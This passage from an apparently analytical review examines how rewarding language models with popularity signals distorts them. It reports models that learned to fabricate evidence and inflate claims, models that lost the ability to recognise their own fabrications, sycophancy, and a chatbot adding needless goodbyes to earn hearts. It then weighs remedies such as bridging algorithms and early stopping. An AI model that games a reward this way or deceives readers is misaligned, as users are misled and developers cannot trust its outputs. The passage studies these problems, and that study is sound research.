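Not all of these fabrications were lies. Wei and colleagues showed the models their own fabricated claims and asked whether each one was true. As training went on, the models got worse at recognising the fabrications, even though the later ones were more obvious. So a developer can't expect to catch fabrications just by asking the model whether it is being honest.

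The juror's estimate fits the definition of endorsement better than a like or an upvote, because it is a judgement that a view is right. But rewarding the model based on this estimate taught it to fabricate evidence, because false evidence persuades anyone who believes it.

### Which predictions came true

Inflated claims are the best supported of the distortions we expected from the evidence on citing, voting and sharing. Truthfulness fell in all six models that Scott and Roberts trained on ordinary chat, and both simulated audiences rewarded invented details. Real readers also seem to reward such details. *PushGen* (2025) describes a system for writing push notifications, which often get many more clicks when they mention a celebrity or a specific number. Its developers avoided reinforcement learning because it could lead the model to invent facts. The main exception is Llama's more accurate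 news posts, which remain unexplained.

The evidence on sycophancy is mixed. OpenAI's update fits the prediction, but in Scott and Roberts's experiment sycophancy fell in five of the six models trained on ordinary chat. Most of the changes were tiny, though the two Falcon models improved considerably, from 0.48 to 0.38 and from 0.47 to 0.36. These results are less surprising than they seem, because the prediction concerned a reward model that can identify the forum it is writing for, and Scott and Roberts had deliberately removed the subreddit. When they restored it, along with the time, Falcon-1B's sycophancy rose to 0.59, higher than before any training. Only one model supports this explanation, however, since Pythia-1B's sycophancy hardly changed.

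The evidence was weaker for the prediction that training would make models more provocative. El and Zou did find more populist language in campaign statements, up from 26.7% to 30.0% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 24.5% for Llama with the simpler method. But rewarding Meta's chatbot for hearts made it sweeter, and toxicity fell in five of the six models that Scott and Roberts trained on ordinary chat. Among those trained on Reddit conversations, toxicity rose in three and fell in three. Anger may help posts spread but not help a chatbot earn hearts in private chats. The prediction was mainly about shares, and none of these teams trained a model on real shares.

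Longer replies can look more authoritative, but Meta's hearts experiment didn't produce them either. Average reply length changed by no more than 2%. Han and colleagues had checked beforehand that length had little effect on their reward model's scores, so the small change may be due more to their precautions than to the hearts. None of these studies reports testing whether training added jargon or removed minority views.

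Some changes during training have causes other than the reward. Nie and colleagues hid every emoji from their reward model so that it could not favour them, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. The policy model was apparently copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Without this check, the increase would have seemed to come from the reward model.

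The needless goodbyes were not among the predictions. They follow from the same mechanism, since saying goodbye is easy and is associated with hearts, but predicting them would require knowing when people give hearts. Han and colleagues found them by reading the model's replies. A developer who tested only for the expected distortions would have missed them.

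## Ways to bring the signal closer to endorsement

Developers can correct some of these faults by classifying citations, changing what sites ask voters, or using the counts differently in training. Researchers have tried most of these remedies only when ranking content for human readers. Few teams have used any of them to train a model, and hardly any have also trained the same model without the remedy for comparison.

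### Sorting citations by attitude

An obvious fix for citation counts is to stop counting criticism as approval. A developer could use software like scite's to label each citation as supporting, disputing or mentioning the cited work, then subtract the disputes or count only the support. Tahamtan and Bornmann explain that such labeling has become much easier because publishers such as Elsevier and Springer now provide papers in a format that marks where each citation occurs.

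Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well these classifiers detect criticism, because negative citations can be rare. If 2.4% of citations are negative, as in the immunology papers, software that never detected any criticism would be 97.6% accurate. Tahamtan and Bornmann report that a 2006 scheme classified citations as positive, negative or neutral with 83% accuracy, and current language models presumably do better. Suppose a better classifier catches 80% of the criticisms and wrongly flags 2% of other citations. Among 1,000 citations, it would flag 19 of the 24 criticisms and about 20 other citations, so about half of its flags would be wrong.

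Subtracting criticisms would change few labels, because authors rarely criticize the work they cite. Counting only supporting citations would change more labels but leave very little data. In scite's figures, 4.3% of citations supported the cited work. At that rate, a paper with 20 citations would have about one supporting citation, and would tie with a 12-citation paper about 38% of the time. Sorting citations therefore works best for heavily cited papers.

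Sorting citations also misses authors who reject a paper and don't cite it, and it doesn't show what an author thinks of a paper they only mention. Tong and colleagues used plain citation totals, and nobody seems to have trained a reward model on sorted citations.

### Separate votes for quality and agreement

LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, gives readers two votes on each comment, one for whether they want to see more like it and one for whether they agree with it. Only the first affects the author's standing and the order of the comments. The reason for separating them, according to *Thoughts on voting as approve/disapprove and agree/disagree*, is that many people upvote only what they agree with. This favours arguments for conclusions that readers already hold, although the most valuable comments are probably those that challenge those conclusions.

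Separate votes for quality and agreement would help with voters who admire an argument but reject its conclusion. Suppose two comments have equal agreement scores, but one has a quality score of 40 and the other 5. By pairing comments like these, a developer could teach a reward model what readers consider a good contribution, largely apart from which side it takes. To learn which views readers endorse, the developer could use the agreement votes instead.

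But readers may not make two separate judgements. On the Effective Altruism Forum, which adopted the same system, the two scores usually rise together. Readers may overrate comments they agree with, or true comments may be both more useful and easier to agree with, and we can't tell which from the totals. Some LessWrong users also disliked having to make a second decision and expected to skip it, so the two scores may come from different people.

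Like any net score, the agreement score can hide disagreement among voters, so a developer would need the votes for and against separately. No published project seems to have trained a model on these paired votes. Two forums with similar readers would also be a narrow sample of human values.

### Comparing items with equal exposure

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset limits the advantage of being posted early by labeling a comment as preferred only if it was posted later than the other comment in the pair and still scored higher. Pairs in which the earlier comment scored higher get no label.

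Under this rule, the first comment in a thread can never be the preferred one in a pair. If later comments tend to be longer, or to correct earlier ones, a reward model could learn to favour those features whatever readers thought of them.

Developers have trained models on this dataset, but these projects don't show whether the timing rule helps. *VPO* used it to train two models, taking at most five pairs from each post to limit the influence of busy threads. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* also used it, but scored the results with a preference model trained partly on these votes. A proper test would train one model on pairs chosen with the rule and another on pairs chosen without it, then ask people to compare their responses.

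Requiring a wide gap between the scores may make little difference. *WorldPM* (2025) grouped pairs of Stack Exchange answers by the difference in their scores, from one or two points to 11 or more. The size of the gap did not affect how well the resulting preference models performed.

The timing rule also doesn't correct for display position. Suppose 800 people see the top comment in a thread and 200 see the tenth. If the top comment gets 40 upvotes and the tenth gets 16, the top one has more upvotes, but only 5% of the people who saw it upvoted it, compared with 8% for the tenth. Upvotes per viewer are therefore a better measure than total upvotes. But the people who scroll as far as the tenth comment may be unusually keen, so shuffling the order for some readers would be better still. Only the site can shuffle the comments, and outside developers usually don't know how many people saw each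 one.

A study of Community Notes shows how much exposure can matter. On X, volunteers write these notes to add context to misleading posts, other volunteers rate them, and X shows the public only those that pass. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an AI note writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Of the AI notes, 13.1% passed, compared with 18.0% of the human notes.

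However, X let the AI write about a post only after enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, two thirds of the human notes came first. The median human note received 51 ratings and the median AI note 22, and X's formula lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker kept only the ratings of people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 versus 0.18). The AI notes in this comparison also passed more often, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The comparison still isn't perfectly fair, because what a rater learns from the first note may change their opinion of the second.

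A site can also hide the counts until people have voted, which should reduce the copying seen in the experiments with planted votes and download counts. Community Notes, originally called Birdwatch, does a version of this by publishing ratings only after 48 hours (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, *Birdwatch*, 2022). When it checks whether a rater is reliable, it counts only ratings made before the note had a public label to copy. Hiding counts still leaves the author's name and reputation in view, and it can't repair votes already cast.

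### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes was designed for a problem that equal exposure can't fix, which is that a large group can outvote everyone else. It uses a "bridging" algorithm, which favours notes that appeal to people with different views. The algorithm predicts each rating from four parts:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and $i_u$ is how lenient rater $u$ is. The product $f_u f_n$ is high when the rater's viewpoint matches the note's and negative when they clash. The note term $i_n$ is the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain, and it alone determines whether the note passes. In the 2022 version it had to reach 0.40. The algorithm infers viewpoints from who tends to rate the same notes alike, without any data on raters' politics, and Li and Bakker report that these viewpoints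 correspond closely to left and right.

Suppose 80 left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 20 right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +1. All are equally lenient, so their rater terms are zero, and $\mu$ is 0.2. They rate two notes:

| | Helpful, left | Helpful, right | Helpful, all | Viewpoint of note | Note term |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Note A | 90% | 10% | 74% | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |

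For note A, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.9 for raters on the left and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.1 for raters on the right, which matches the table. Note A wins a simple vote, but only note B passes.

Now suppose that only the left-leaning raters see note C, and 90% of them find it helpful. Their average rating is 0.7 above the general mean, which could be due to the note's helpfulness, its viewpoint or both. Wojcik and colleagues penalize large terms, five times as heavily for the note term, which represents helpfulness, as for the viewpoint term. The exact fit with the smallest penalty has a note term of about 0.12 and a viewpoint term of −0.58. Note C therefore fails until raters on the other side also find it helpful.

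Surveys of Twitter users suggest that bridging works better than a simple vote. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by bridging algorithms were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. People who saw notes that at least 84% of raters had called helpful were 22% less likely to agree. Republicans rated the notes chosen by bridging about 10 points more helpful than those chosen by the baseline methods, and Democrats rated them about 3 points more helpful.

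Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, used this survey to choose among several algorithms, so the chosen algorithm's result was probably partly luck. In a new survey the following April, the reduction was 26%. That survey included only notes that the algorithm had scored highly, so it can't show how much better those notes were than notes chosen by a simple vote.

Bridging comes closer than a total to showing what people value in common. But it can't separate prejudices both sides share from truths both recognise. It also leaves out whatever one side rejects, so a minority's justified complaint against the majority would fail, as note A does.

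One side can also block a note by refusing to support it. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note unhelpful. The note lost its status within about a day, though the appeal may not have been the cause.

The way X selects its raters may also weaken assumption 2. Since September 2022, X has granted or withdrawn contributors' right to write notes based partly on whether their ratings match the final outcome. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of raters with the minority viewpoint then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained had moved towards the centre. Among 1,202 people active before and after the change, the correlation between viewpoint match and rating fell from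 0.79 to 0.53. This could mean that people had begun to rate notes as they expected others to.

Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 may also have changed behaviour, but the drift was larger among established raters than among new ones, which is consistent with the rule having caused it. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose judgements are consistent once the formula has accounted for their viewpoint, even if they often disagree with the majority. This weighting predicted ratings better in past data, but X did not use it in the versions they studied.

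### Training models to write notes

The same scores could train a model. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reward model that would predict how different kinds of people would rate a note. The developer would calculate the note term from these simulated ratings and use it as the reward, so a policy model would get little reward for notes that please only one side. Several of the researchers worked on Community Notes, and they insisted that only people should rate the published notes.

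Li and colleagues also warned that if helpfulness ratings don't perfectly follow accuracy, a model could learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong but look well sourced. It could also settle on a single bland style that offends nobody. They suggested adding a reward for novelty to prevent this, but they did not train a model.

X's own team has since trained a customised version of the Grok language model on Community Notes data. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the model learned from what people had previously found helpful. They don't specify the reward, so it may not be the one Li and colleagues proposed.

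In June 2026, the system built around this model wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that passed, while using only 22% of the ratings. But the system also uses an ordinary Grok model, filters drafts before submission and deletes notes that get poor early ratings. These steps would raise the success rate even if the training had no effect. Miller and colleagues report no test of the same system without the training, so we don't know how much the training helps.

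### Feedback on stated norms

Sites can also ask whether content meets a particular standard. In *Beyond Likes*, Wu and Zhao (2025) gave 496 Americans four political questions, each with four real Reddit comments, and asked which comment they would most like to post. Two comments were popular but scored low for constructiveness, and two were unpopular but scored high. The language model GPT-4o had produced the constructiveness scores from principles of positive psychology, but participants saw each one labelled as an "expert" score.

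| What participants saw | Chose a comment with a high "expert" score |
|---|---:|
| No scores | 67.2% |
| Popularity only | 50.9% |
| "Expert" score only | 83.5% |
| Both scores | 68.5% |

Adding the "expert" score to the popularity score raised the share by 17.6 points. (The paper gives 32.6, which is the difference between the second and third rows.) But showing no scores did almost as well, so the structured feedback cancelled the effect of popularity without improving on people's own choices.

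These choices don't show that participants accepted the standard, since some may have deferred to the word "expert". The standard is also debatable. It favours a warm, constructive tone, so a blunt comment that exposes a lie might score badly. Whoever writes the scoring rules decides what counts as good. That may be reasonable, but the scores are then no longer evidence of what the community values.

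Community Notes gets structured feedback from people instead. Raters can attach reasons to a rating, such as poor sources or biased language, so developers can see why a note failed. Miller and colleagues use a small model trained on these reasons and on the notes' final status to pick the best of up to three drafts, whereas Wu and Zhao tested their feedback only on people's choices. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a newer version in which people rate and comment on an AI's draft, and the AI revises it.

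### Combining rewards and stopping early

Even a repaired count will contain errors that training can exploit, so developers may want to add rewards for other qualities. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) describes models that learned to write peer reviews and authors' replies from several rewards, none of them based on counts. The rewards for correct formatting and tool use levelled off within 100 training steps, while a reward for avoiding invented content kept rising throughout. The paper argues that the simple rewards were still necessary, because without them training could reinforce malformed answers that scored well on the others.

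If a developer adds the rewards together, a model can offset a loss on one with a gain on another. Suppose exaggeration raises the predicted count by 2 and lowers an accuracy score by 1. Exaggeration still raises the total reward unless the developer gives accuracy at least twice the weight of the count. Meta's chatbot learned to say needless goodbyes despite separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. A stricter design would give no reward to an answer that fails the accuracy check, however popular it is. This prevents popularity from making up for inaccuracy, but it relies entirely on the check, and no such check exists for many questions about values.

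Stopping training early loses less of the true gain than it might seem to. In the earlier illustration of Gao, Schulman and Hilton's formula, the true gain peaked at 1.25 when $d$, the distance the policy model had moved, was 2.5. Stopping at 1.5 would still give 1.05, or 84% of the maximum, while continuing to 4 would leave only 0.8. But the predicted count rises throughout, so the developer can't use it to decide when to stop. People need to judge samples of the model's output during training, and the developer should stop when they no longer see improvement.

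Researchers have tested early stopping and drift penalties in training, though mostly with an AI judge instead of human judges. These limits prevent a model from drifting into text that only the reward model rates highly, but they don't improve the reward itself.

### Finding candidates for careful judgement

A developer can also use the count only to choose which items people review. In the earlier worked example, the highest-scoring of 100 items had an average endorsement of 1.25. Suppose the developer gives the ten highest-scoring items to a panel that can recognise endorsement perfectly. The panel's favourite would average about 2.2, compared with 1.5 if it had picked from ten random items and 2.5 if it had examined all 100. A real panel would do worse, but it would still have to review only ten items instead of 100.

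In their 2021 experiments, Askell and colleagues trained models first on votes and then on a smaller, more careful dataset. The largest current example of this two-step approach comes from ranking content on X, which uses requests for notes and other reactions to nominate posts, while human raters decide which notes the public sees. In June 2026, the broadest feed for AI note writers contained 682,889 posts. A model predicted which posts would get a successful note, partly from likes, replies and views, and kept 116,649. Miller and colleagues' system submitted notes on 8,981 of those, and raters approved notes on 946.

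Under this division of labour, a popular post can't earn a note merely by being popular, but the count still determines which posts the raters consider. The prediction step reduced the feed's coverage of posts on which people had written successful notes from 73.4% to 55.8%. It deliberately drops posts that too few people have seen to attract enough ratings. A developer who chose candidates by citations or upvotes would lose good papers and comments in the same way, and a panel couldn't recover them because it would never see them.
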